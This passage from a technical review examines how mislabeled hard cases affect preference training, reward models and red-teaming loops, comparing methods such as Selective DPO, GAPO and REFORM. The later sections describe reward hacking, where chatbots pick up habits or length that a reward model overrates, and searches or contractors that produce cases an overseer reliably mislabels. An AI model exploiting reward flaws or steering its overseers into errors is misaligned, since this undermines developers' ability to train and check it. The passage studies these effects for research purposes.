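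Comparing the teachers' answers can't show which kind of error they make, because an error of the same size and direction in every teacher doesn't change how they disagree. Li and Cai show that clean labels can provide the missing information. In their setting, the number of clean labels needed to choose among teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

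### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose tested ways to divide a labeling budget between cheap and good labels. They priced a good label at $1 and a cheap one, from a small language model, at 10 cents. They trained the student, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks, with the good labels chosen at random or by uncertainty sampling.

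| Budget | Good labels at random | Good labels on uncertain cases | Best share of cheap labels (random / uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 60% | all / all |
| $65 | 70% | 70% | all / all |
| $257 | 77% | 79% | 90% / 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 82% | 30% / 90% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 87% | none / none |

Small budgets were best spent entirely on cheap labels, and large budgets entirely on good ones. Focusing the good labels on uncertain cases helped only at budgets in between, and only by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 or 2. The trade-off also shifted with the size of the student model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent on a broad knowledge test after training on ten good examples, so cheap labels could add almost nothing.

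These experiments used one average quality for the cheap labels, but the majority-vote arithmetic suggests that the best choice varies from case to case. Suppose a good label is wrong 10 percent of the time, however hard the case. On an easy case, where a cheap label is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority vote of three cheap labels is almost as accurate as one good label and costs 30 cents. On a hard case, where a cheap label is wrong 45 percent of the time, matching one good label takes about 160 cheap ones, which cost $16. If the cheap labelers share their errors, no number of cheap labels is enough. A developer with both kinds would therefore use the good labels on the hard cases, provided the better overseer is still more accurate there.

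One result from reinforcement learning fits this reasoning. Some developers train a model without an answer key by rewarding whichever answer it gives most often, but the model can collapse onto its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which supplying correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented this collapse when the experimenters targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

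## What happens when reward models train on hard pairs

An overseer who labels most hard preference pairs correctly will still mislabel some. The damage from these errors depends on how strongly each label influences the model during training, and on whether the developer increases that influence by sampling hard pairs more often.

### The pull of a contradicted label

Reward training usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes choices between pairs. In this model, an overseer prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. The overseer picks A 88 percent of the time when g is 2, 62 percent when g is 0.5, and 50 percent when the scores are equal.

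Fitting the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood means minimizing the logistic loss. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a pair affects the score gap. At a margin of m it is 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is always below 1. AdaBoost's weight, exp(−m), is unbounded, so plain reward training resembles LogitBoost more than AdaBoost.

The resemblance holds only while the developer draws every pair equally often, because drawing a pair more often multiplies its pull. A developer who sampled pairs in proportion to 1 + exp(−m) would turn the logistic pull into exp(−m), which is AdaBoost's weight. Sampling in proportion to each pair's current loss moves the pull partway toward that weight. The table compares the total pull of a pair at each margin with that of an undecided pair.

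| Margin | Logistic loss, even sampling | Logistic loss, sampling in proportion to loss | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.0 | 14 | 148 |
| −2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At a margin of −2, sampling by loss is already nearly as focused as AdaBoost, and it neglects easy pairs even more.

The logistic loss caps the pull of each pair, but many wrong labels can still exert a large pull together. If 5 percent of labels are wrong and the model ranks every pair correctly by the same gap, the wrong labels exert half of the total pull once that gap reaches ln 19, or about 2.9, which is enough to stop the gap from growing. Under the exponential loss, this happens at half that gap, or about 1.5.

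Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels favor the worse answer more often when two answers are close in quality, so ordinary training already allows for such errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from this model and kept fixed throughout training. Although 33.6 percent of the labels differed from their noise-free versions, the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The theory also predicts that more comparisons are needed before the trend shows when labels are noisy.

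This allowance breaks down if the developer uses the labels to choose pairs. Suppose that in a common type of pair, A's true score is 1 higher than B's, so 73 percent of labels favor A. An earlier model ranks A first, and the developer triples the weight of every label that contradicts that ranking. For every 100 labels, those favoring B now have a total weight of 81, against 73 for A, so the best fit ranks B first. Tripling the contradicting labels subtracts ln 3, about 1.1, from the fitted gap, which reverses the ranking for every type of pair with a smaller true gap. If the developer keeps updating the weights as the model changes, the gap settles near zero instead, and the model scores A and B about equally. Choosing the same pairs because their answers were close, without looking at the labels, would leave the ratio at 73 to 27.

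### Direct preference optimization

Most of the experiments on hard pairs skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts with two copies of a language model, trains one and freezes the other. An answer's score is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained copy's probability of writing that answer to the frozen copy's. Training minimizes the logistic loss on the gap between the scores of the two answers in each pair.

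For example, if β is 0.1 and the trained copy is ten times as likely as the frozen one to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (ln 10 + ln 2), or about 0.3. The copies are identical when training starts, so every margin is zero and every pair pulls equally on the score gap. The focus on contradicted pairs develops as training proceeds.

### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

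Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that overly difficult pairs harm training even when their labels are correct, because they exceed the model's capacity. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the model kept the preferred answer ahead by a fixed gap. They did this in 40 runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs, even with different training samples.

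Tracking every training step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used held-out loss to measure difficulty. They split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. For each of the four models, this averaged loss had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 with the average learning step.

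In the main experiment, they trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B for one pass over each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-7k, which has a reputation for high quality. The models saw all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50 or 60 percent. On both datasets, every model did better without the hardest pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. On UltraFeedback, the hardest pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent across the four models.

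Selective DPO, the method Gao and colleagues built on this finding, ranks the pairs by held-out loss and trains only on the easier ones. The table shows results for UltraFeedback, where it trained on the easiest half. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. The length-controlled rate corrects for AI judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Method | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, raw | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw |
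|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| WPO, the strongest rival method | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Dropping the hardest half of the pairs lowered one model's math score. Mistral-7B scored 40.7 percent on the GSM8K math problems before preference training, 30.4 percent after DPO and 14.5 percent after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the missing hard pairs, many of which involve math. Training on the easiest 60 percent of pairs instead of the easiest 50 percent brought the score back up to 28.6 percent. The other three models lost much less or nothing relative to their scores before preference training.

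Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, retested Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8 to 30.4 percent, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4 to 8.9 percent. On a version of Llama that already followed instructions well, its length-controlled rate was 3.3 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for DPO. Gao and colleagues, who developed Selective DPO, acknowledge that it favors longer answers, so some of the raw gain probably comes from length. A rate as low as 3.3 percent might also reflect poorly chosen settings.

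### What the flipping test can rule out

Gao and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels caused the harm. Using Mistral-7B and Argilla-7k, they flipped the labels of the 40 percent of pairs with the highest held-out loss and trained again. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

But, as with the pairs that Yeh and Li flipped, this helps only if most of the flipped labels were wrong. In a set of 7,000 pairs, the hardest 40 percent are 2,800 pairs. If 30 percent of those have wrong labels, flipping them all corrects 840 labels and makes 1,960 correct ones wrong. If the other labels are all correct, the error rate of the whole set rises from 12 to 28 percent. The test's failure is therefore evidence against most of the hardest labels being wrong, but the test would also have failed if 30 percent of them were.

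Gao and colleagues ran a narrower test that gives better evidence. They used an outside reward model, ArmoRM, to identify suspect labels in UltraFeedback and flipped only those. This improved on DPO by less than one point in every column of the table. The result suggests that the errors ArmoRM can detect explain little of the harm, though flipping would not correct errors that ArmoRM shares with the labels.

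Held-out loss is high both for wrong labels and for correct labels on pairs the model can't judge, and Gao and colleagues' examples include both kinds. Near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct, but the prompts ask for adding very long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely mislabeled, unusual in style or conceptually complex. In one of these, the prompt asks for punctuation, and a long travel advertisement is labeled better than a short, correctly punctuated line.

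The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from varying model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on Argilla-7k, with ten runs per size, and fitted a curve to the win rate as they added harder pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64 percent for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71 percent for 7 billion and 81 percent for 14 billion. Larger models can apparently learn from pairs that are too hard for smaller ones.

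However, wrong labels could produce a similar trend. A better model contradicts fewer correct labels, so wrong labels make up more of the high-loss end of its ranking. If 15 percent of labels were wrong and a model ranked all of them last, the best share to keep would be about 85 percent. Gao and colleagues found that a 7B model gained less when a 3B model ranked the pairs for it, but both explanations predict that.

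The trend also fits the view that a rigid model class causes most of the harm. But each pair appeared only once in training, so the models had little opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

### Training against the closest rejected answers

In *HPS*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead increased the emphasis on hard pairs, using a method called hard preference sampling. A rejected answer counts as hard if a reward model gives it a high score, which puts it close to the preferred answer. The idea is that a model that learns to reject the closest alternatives will reject worse ones too.

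The researchers generated 100 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. At each training step, the method draws one rejected answer with a probability proportional to exp(γr), where r is the answer's score. When γ is 5, the method is about 12 times as likely to draw an answer as one that scores 0.5 lower. The researchers raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the method drew mostly easy rejected answers in the first half and mostly hard ones in the second.

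When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on HH-RLHF, its average margin, without the factor β, was 0.35 with DPO and 2.72 with hard preference sampling. A different reward model scored the quality of the answers practically the same, at 0.431 and 0.430. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin improved only from −5.44 to −5.36, and the quality score fell from 0.417 to 0.407.

The new method did better when a language model judged the answers. Its answers beat DPO's on 59 percent of HH-RLHF prompts, lost on 14 percent and tied on the rest. In a small study with 20 people and 30 prompts, its answers received an average rating of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for DPO's.

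The large gain in margin depended on the settings. With 5 answers per prompt instead of 100, the margin was 0.60, compared with 0.17 for DPO. With β at 0.25 instead of 0.1, both margins were negative, at −0.15 and −0.21. The method also trains directly for a wide margin, so the human and AI ratings are better evidence of improvement, and they suggest that emphasizing hard rejected answers can help a little.

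The main experiments did not include deliberately wrong labels, so they don't show how well the method works with them. The method draws answers according to their reward scores, so the trained model's disagreement with a label doesn't make that pair more likely to be selected. But the reward model is more likely to misrank two answers when their scores are similar. If it overrates invented citations, it may rank an answer that contains them above an honest one, and the method would then train the model especially strongly against the honest answer.

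### Pairs with nearly equal ratings

Pang and colleagues define a hard pair as one whose two answers received nearly equal ratings from the language models that labeled the data. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k have ratings less than one point apart. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, performance fell as the rating gap narrowed.

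They suspect a side effect of DPO is partly responsible. Two similar answers share many words and phrases, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the preferred one. Their method, MixDPO, avoids this by changing the loss for hard pairs. It first applies DPO to the easy pairs, then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each hard pair, ignoring the rejected one.

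| Method, on Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts. With Mistral-7B, it again did best on AlpacaEval 2 and roughly tied with DPO on Arena-Hard. Pang and colleagues also tested a version that stopped training before the hard pairs. Compared with that version, imitating the preferred answers in the hard pairs raised the length-controlled win rate without lowering the raw win rate much.

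These results counted only the roughly 10 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps as hard. When Pang and colleagues counted about a quarter of the data as hard, the length-controlled rate dropped to 6.5 percent. When they counted half, it was 3.8 percent, no better than before preference training. Imitation evidently can't replace comparison across a whole dataset.

MixDPO offers only limited support for hard-case oversight, because it uses the comparison label on a hard pair only to choose which answer the model imitates. If both answers are about equally good, a wrong label does little harm. From these pairs, the model learns what a good answer looks like, which a developer could also teach with a single answer and no comparison.

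*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests emphasis on weak preferences more directly. Its method uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, then trains the model to give the stronger one a wider margin. The paper compares two ways of selecting pairs of preferences for Llama-3.2-3B. One made every preference in UltraFeedback the stronger of a pair equally often. The other paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were the stronger of a pair more often than weak ones.

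The equal version predicted 80 percent of held-out labels, compared with 71 percent for both the random version and plain DPO. But its written answers beat plain DPO's only 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for the random version's. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the equal version overfitted noisy, weak preferences. It classified more of the weak preferences correctly, but fewer of the strong ones.

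The gain in accuracy seems to have come from the selection alone, since it remained when the researchers replaced the preference-strength labels with random ones. The held-out labels also came from the same source as the training labels, so a model can score well on them by learning patterns specific to that source. A developer who judged hard-case training by this accuracy would have chosen the version that wrote worse answers.

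A simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports the same conclusion. As the comparisons became more ambiguous, the model's choices fell further short of the best available ones, even on clean test data. The paper suggests filtering out ambiguous pairs.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Filtering loses information, so some methods keep doubtful pairs and adjust the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that one such method, Robust DPO, assumes each label flips with a known probability ε. Robust DPO takes 1 − ε times the loss on the recorded label, subtracts ε times the loss on the opposite label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε.

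Differentiating this loss gives a pull of 1/(1 + exp(m)) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is the ordinary pull plus a constant. When ε is 10 percent, the constant is 0.125. A pair whose label the model confidently contradicts has a pull of about 1.125, and one whose label it confidently agrees with has a pull of about 0.125. Nine in ten labels are right, so for a very confident model the total pull from right labels balances the total from wrong ones, and the wrong labels no longer pull the scores down.

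The extra constant is the slope of the unhinged loss, which weights every example equally. Robust DPO thus limits the effect of wrong labels by restoring some weight to easy pairs, though the contradicted pairs also get slightly more weight than before.

The correction assumes that all pairs are equally likely to have a wrong label. Pan and colleagues point out that errors in preference data depend on the case, and that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If 34 percent of labels flip on the closest quarter of pairs and 2 percent on the rest, the average is 10 percent. The right constant would be about 1.06 for the close pairs and 0.02 for the others. Using the constant for the average, 0.125, on every pair makes the correction six times too large for the clear pairs and more than eight times too small for the close ones. Buying extra labels for close pairs makes the mismatch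 worse, unless the developer estimates the error rate for those pairs separately.

### Lowering the weight of doubtful pairs

If several people label each pair, their votes show which labels are doubtful. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the votes to estimate how reliable each annotator is and which answer in each pair is probably better. The two estimates depend on each other, so the method updates them in turn until they stop changing. It then gives each pair a training weight that rises with the agreement among reliable annotators.

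The weight is ½(1 + tanh(s/λ)), where s is one minus the entropy of the vote and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With equally reliable annotators and λ at 0.5, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.98, a four-to-one vote 0.75 and a three-to-two vote 0.53. The correction is mild because the weight never falls below one half. Shared errors also count as consensus, so a pair gets the highest possible weight if the panel unanimously approves an invented citation.

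*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, a method that avoids the need for several votes by testing how fragile each pair's margin is. For every batch of pairs, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest. Pairs whose margins fall most get the least weight. Because the weight depends on this fall, GAPO removes the feature of the logistic loss that most resembles boosting, which is that a pair gains weight merely because the model contradicts its label.

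In one test of GAPO, researchers trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback after flipping 20 percent of the labels at random. GAPO's length-controlled win rate was 27.8 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, and 25.1 percent for SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. The raw win rates were 29.9 percent for GAPO, 23.3 percent for Dr.DPO and 24.6 percent for SimPO. GAPO also beat SimPO on the original labels, by 35.7 to 32.1 percent, so its advantage over SimPO isn't limited to data with added noise. Each GAPO training step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step.

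GAPO only partly separates wrong labels from right ones. At the end of training, 30 percent of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs had flipped labels, compared with 17 percent of the highest-weighted fifth. Discarding the lowest fifth would remove about 30 percent of the wrong labels and 17 percent of the correct ones. With such a weak signal, reducing the weights gradually is safer than discarding pairs.

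Cho and colleagues also flipped labels according to answer length, which created a false preference for short answers. When they flipped 20 percent or more, Dr.DPO did worse than plain DPO, while GAPO's accuracy declined smoothly and stayed the highest. The result comes from a small, 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it shows that protection against random errors may not extend to errors that follow a pattern.

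Developers could also miss the damage if they watch only accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels swapped at random. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, still ranked more than 61 percent of pairs correctly when 30 percent of labels were swapped, but its average margin had already halved at about 16 percent. The larger model, with 2 billion parameters, had its margin halve at about 33 percent. As more labels were swapped, scores also tracked answer length more closely. A model trained to produce high-scoring answers could exploit that by writing longer ones.

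### Why the results can all be true

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they call different pairs hard and do different things with them.

| Work | What makes a pair hard | How wrong labels enter | What the researchers did with hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High held-out loss | A wrong label raises the loss | Removed them |
| Zou and colleagues | High reward score for the rejected answer | The reward model may misrank close answers | Drew them more often late in training |
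| Pang and colleagues | Small gap in ratings | Close ratings are easily reversed | Imitated the preferred answer |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Small gap in ratings | Close ratings are easily reversed | Gave them the same role as clear pairs |

Gao and colleagues compared some of these measures and found that neither the gap in GPT-4's ratings nor the gap in a reward model's scores reliably tracked held-out loss. A correct and an incorrect sum can have a wide gap in ratings but a high loss, because a small model can't add the numbers. Two equally good poems have nearly equal ratings, but the model is likely to be undecided between them, which gives a middling loss of about 0.7. The highest losses occur only when the model disagrees with the label. Selective DPO and MixDPO may therefore both be right about the pairs they each treat as hard.

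How hard pairs are used in training matters as much as how hardness is measured. DPO did worse when it trained on more high-loss pairs or on pairs with nearly equal ratings. Pang and colleagues got some value from close pairs by dropping the comparison, and Zou and colleagues got some by training on easy rejected answers first. Neither result supports giving extra weight to labels that conflict with the model's current predictions, which is the part of hard-case oversight most similar to AdaBoost.

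None of these experiments retrained on the high-loss pairs after trusted overseers had relabeled them. If training on the relabeled pairs improved performance, wrong labels would explain much of the harm that Gao and colleagues found. If performance still fell, but fell less for larger models, the capacity explanation would be much stronger.

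## What happens in red-teaming loops

The experiments on hard preference pairs used pairs from existing datasets. A red-teaming loop instead creates new hard cases, which here means inputs that someone found by searching for the current model's failures. Whoever finds a case often helps decide its label.

### One round of the loop

Each round has five steps, and wrong labels can enter or gain influence at most of them:

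1. **Search.** People or another model look for inputs on which the current model fails. Someone, or some program, has to decide when an attempt has succeeded, and a mistake in that decision looks like a discovery.
2. **Label.** An overseer judges the find, or a rule assigns a label without any judgment. Most wrong labels enter here.
3. **Add.** The developer puts the finds into the training data. Repeating or paraphrasing them also multiplies the wrong labels.
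4. **Retrain.** The model learns from the old and new data together, including some of the errors.
5. **Search again.** The next round looks for failures of the retrained model.

A later round can undo a labeling error only if the model hasn't learned it. Suppose a harmless prompt is labeled "harmful". If the retrained model has learned that label, its output matches the overseer's judgment, so the next search passes over the prompt. If it hasn't, the prompt still looks like a failure, and searchers may well find a similar one. An overseer who made a one-off mistake will probably label the new prompt correctly, but one with a persistent error will repeat it and give the model another wrong example to learn from.

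The loop can therefore correct labeling mistakes that the model did not learn, but it tends to hide those that the model learned. Later rounds normally keep the data from earlier ones, so even a corrected mistake stays in the training set unless someone audits it.

### The dose

The damage from wrong labels depends partly on how often the model trains on them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 ordinary cases, 5 percent of them mislabeled, and adds cases found by red-teaming, 30 percent of them mislabeled.

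| Training data | Wrong labels overall | Share of the wrong labels that comes from found cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases only | 5% | 0% |
| 4,000 found cases added, all cases used equally | 6.0% | 19% |
| 40,000 found cases added, all cases used equally | 12.1% | 71% |
| 4,000 found cases fill half of every training batch | 17.5% | 86% |

The second and fourth rows use the same 4,000 cases. In the fourth row, each found case appears in training 25 times as often as an ordinary one, so it has 13 times the average weight. This is above the fourfold cap in the earlier example.

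### When people do the searching

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized test of one round of adversarial data collection, in which people write examples meant to fool a model. Crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers. Some tried to fool the language model BERT and earned a bonus for each success, while others wrote questions without a model.

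The researchers then added 11,330 questions to an original training set of about 23,100 and trained another language model, RoBERTa. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the official answer.

| Questions added | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 28.7% | 47.7% |
| Random questions from workers trying to fool BERT | 37.0% | 47.0% |
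| Only the questions that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |

Keeping only the successful questions did not improve scores on the adversarial tests any further, and it lowered scores on the other test sets by almost five points. RoBERTa ended up worse on those other sets than with no added questions. BERT improved with every addition, but its results on those sets were also best with ordinary questions and worst with successful ones.

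Kaushik and colleagues point out that trying to fool a model skews the questions people write, for example toward numerical reasoning. Wrong answers may be another problem, because wrong labels collect among a model's apparent failures, and other workers checked only about 20 percent of the questions. Roughly a quarter of the questions written to fool BERT succeeded. The study didn't measure how many of those had wrong answers, but if 5 percent of all recorded answers were wrong and BERT contradicted every one, the share would be about a fifth.

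*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a better result from more rounds and stricter checks. Workers wrote statements about ten passages, and a model judged whether each statement followed from its passage. Over 20 rounds, one group wrote adversarial statements, meant to fool a model that the researchers kept updating, while another group wrote ordinary statements without a model. For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary statements produced the more accurate model. By the end, the model trained on adversarial statements made 26 percent fewer errors on an expert-written test about the same passages. Neither kind of data helped noticeably on test sets about other texts.

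These workers earned a bonus only if a statement fooled the model and also passed a label check. Three other workers labeled the statement without seeing the writer's answer. If they disagreed, two more joined, and the statement stayed only if four of the five agreed. The check removed 37 percent of the adversarial statements and 30 percent of the ordinary ones.

Such a check works much better on easy cases. If each worker errs independently 10 percent of the time, it keeps 93 percent of cases, and about 0.1 percent of those have wrong labels. At an error rate of 40 percent, it keeps 48 percent of cases, and 23 percent of those have wrong labels.

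Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to detect whether a character is injured in a new sentence of a story. Over three rounds, they added injuries it had missed to its training data. The average time contractors needed to find a new miss then rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool. Performance on ordinary stories didn't get worse, with every version missing only two or three of 2,447 injuries.

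Labels were much less reliable on the adversarial examples. Two labelers disagreed on 10.2 percent of those in the test set, but on only 0.39 percent of the ordinary test examples. If their errors were independent, each labeler was wrong on about 5 percent of the adversarial examples and 0.2 percent of the ordinary ones. Part of the gap arises because most ordinary sentences contain nothing like an injury, which makes them easier to label.

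The searchers' own judgments were even less reliable. Contractors in the first round were supposed to submit only text they believed described an injury, but the recorded labels marked an injury in just 46 percent of the training examples from that round. If those labels are right, recording every find as an injury would have been wrong more than half the time. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the finds, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier rated as safe. Only 21 percent of these contained an injury, probably because this selection favored paraphrases that had dropped the injury.

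The cases that searchers found made up about 11 percent of the final training data. In an informal test, repeating the small adversarial sets three to five times had almost no effect. This is reassuring about giving such cases more weight, but only in a loop like this one, where labelers judged the cases instead of accepting the searchers' verdicts.

As the classifier improved, the failures that contractors found became more borderline. Ziegler and colleagues could still construct blatant failures themselves by searching in other ways. Later rounds may therefore give overseers harder cases to judge while serious failures remain unfound.

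### When a rule supplies the label

Newer loops often use a model to search for examples and a rule to label them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. A filter then keeps the answers whose two scores differ by an unusually large amount.

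The rule pairs the found answer with an ordinary answer that has an above-average score, and treats the found answer as worse without anyone judging the pair. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs per round and trained a new reward model from scratch each time. They stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded.

The rule works only if the second reward model scores the found answers correctly. But the search is rewarded for any answer that model scores low, including good answers that it underrates. If the model gives low scores to short, correct answers, for instance, the search may produce many of them, and the rule will label them all as worse.

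Bukharin and colleagues had four people check 50 samples per method, without telling them which method had produced each one. They also asked two AI judges. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the found answer was worse.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
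| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People could also rate two answers as similar, so not every unconfirmed label is wrong. The check covered attacks on three large public reward models, but the pairs used for retraining came from attacks on smaller ones, so their error rate may differ. In a simulation where another reward model was used in place of human judgment, the rule was right for 99 percent of the training prompts tested.

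The Llama 405B result for Llama-Nemotron shows the risk of using an AI judge to filter the finds. If the human verdicts are correct, that judge would have thrown out most of the valid ones.

With the retrained reward model, developers could train a language model two to three times as long before its answers got worse, although its best answers improved only a little. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, accuracy rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. It improved on difficult chat and reasoning but fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse. The researchers suspect that the pairs are too similar to one another, so adding more leads to overfitting.

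### When a new answer inherits its label

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), starts with the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones AdaBoost would weight least. For each pair, one language model rewrites the preferred answer into one that the reward model scores too low. Another, trained on reversed preferences, rewrites the rejected answer into one that scores too high. Each new answer keeps the label of the answer it replaces.

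REFORM is meant to keep only the versions that the reward model misranks. A new answer that no longer fits its inherited label can easily pass this filter, as the GPT-3 paraphrases probably did. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the new answers still fit their labels, citing the cost of human labeling, and suggest that a round of human review could be added.

Starting from low-loss pairs probably avoids many scattered errors, because the reward model's scores already match those labels. It does not protect against persistent errors. If a panel approved invented citations and the reward model learned to favor them, pairs with that mistake can have very low loss, and REFORM might copy the mistake into new pairs.

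Training on the original data plus about 10 percent new pairs made the reward model less sensitive, on average, to padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on PKU Beavertails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

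When the researchers trained a finished reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on PKU Beavertails fell to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from wrong labels and how much from leaving out ordinary pairs.

### Why another round may find new failures

Even when retraining fixes the failures a search found, others may remain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling chatbot against a reward model. They used a separate language model to list the habits that earned high scores without improving the replies, such as opening with "Okay" or asking several questions at once.

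They then added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and a top-quarter score from the old reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. This rule is crude, since a reply that opens with "Okay" may still contain the better advice. Relying on the old model's scores also passes on some of its mistakes.

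Retraining barely changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.5 to 78.6 percent. When the researchers trained a new chatbot against the retrained model, an outside measure of quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The new chatbot's bad habits were mostly different from the first one's. By the same reasoning, Bukharin and colleagues' search stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this shows only that the reward model resists that kind of search.

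Other loops use an AI judge to decide what counts as a failure. *ARES* (2026) limits the judge to this role, then repairs the reward model and uses it to retrain the language model. On 100 examples the loop found, a second AI judge agreed with 98 percent of the first judge's "safe" labels and 97 percent of its "unsafe" ones. But if both judges miss a type of failure, the loop never collects examples of it.

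In *CHASE* (2026), pairs of human annotators had agreement scores of only 0.47 to 0.70 on 100 selected finds. An AI judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the annotators' average. The judge may therefore be a good stand-in for a panel, but it could also reproduce the panel's shared mistakes.

### Cases chosen to draw wrong labels

An honest searcher may accidentally cause a labeling error by bringing back a confusing case, but a dishonest one can look for cases that the overseer reliably gets wrong. The dishonest searcher can therefore cause far more errors, even if the overseer is usually accurate.

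Suppose an overseer mislabels 90 percent of an unusual type of case that makes up one in 1,000. A random sample of 4,000 cases would contain about four of this type. A contractor who knows about the weakness could submit 4,000 cases of this type, and 3,600 would get wrong labels. Adding these to the 100,000 ordinary cases in the dose calculation raises the overall rate of wrong labels only from 5 to 8.3 percent. If honest errors made 30 percent of the labels on this type wrong, correct labels on similar cases could still outweigh the wrong ones, but here most of the labels are wrong.

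An automated search that gets credit whenever a judge reports a failure will tend to produce cases the judge gets wrong, even if no one has bad intentions.

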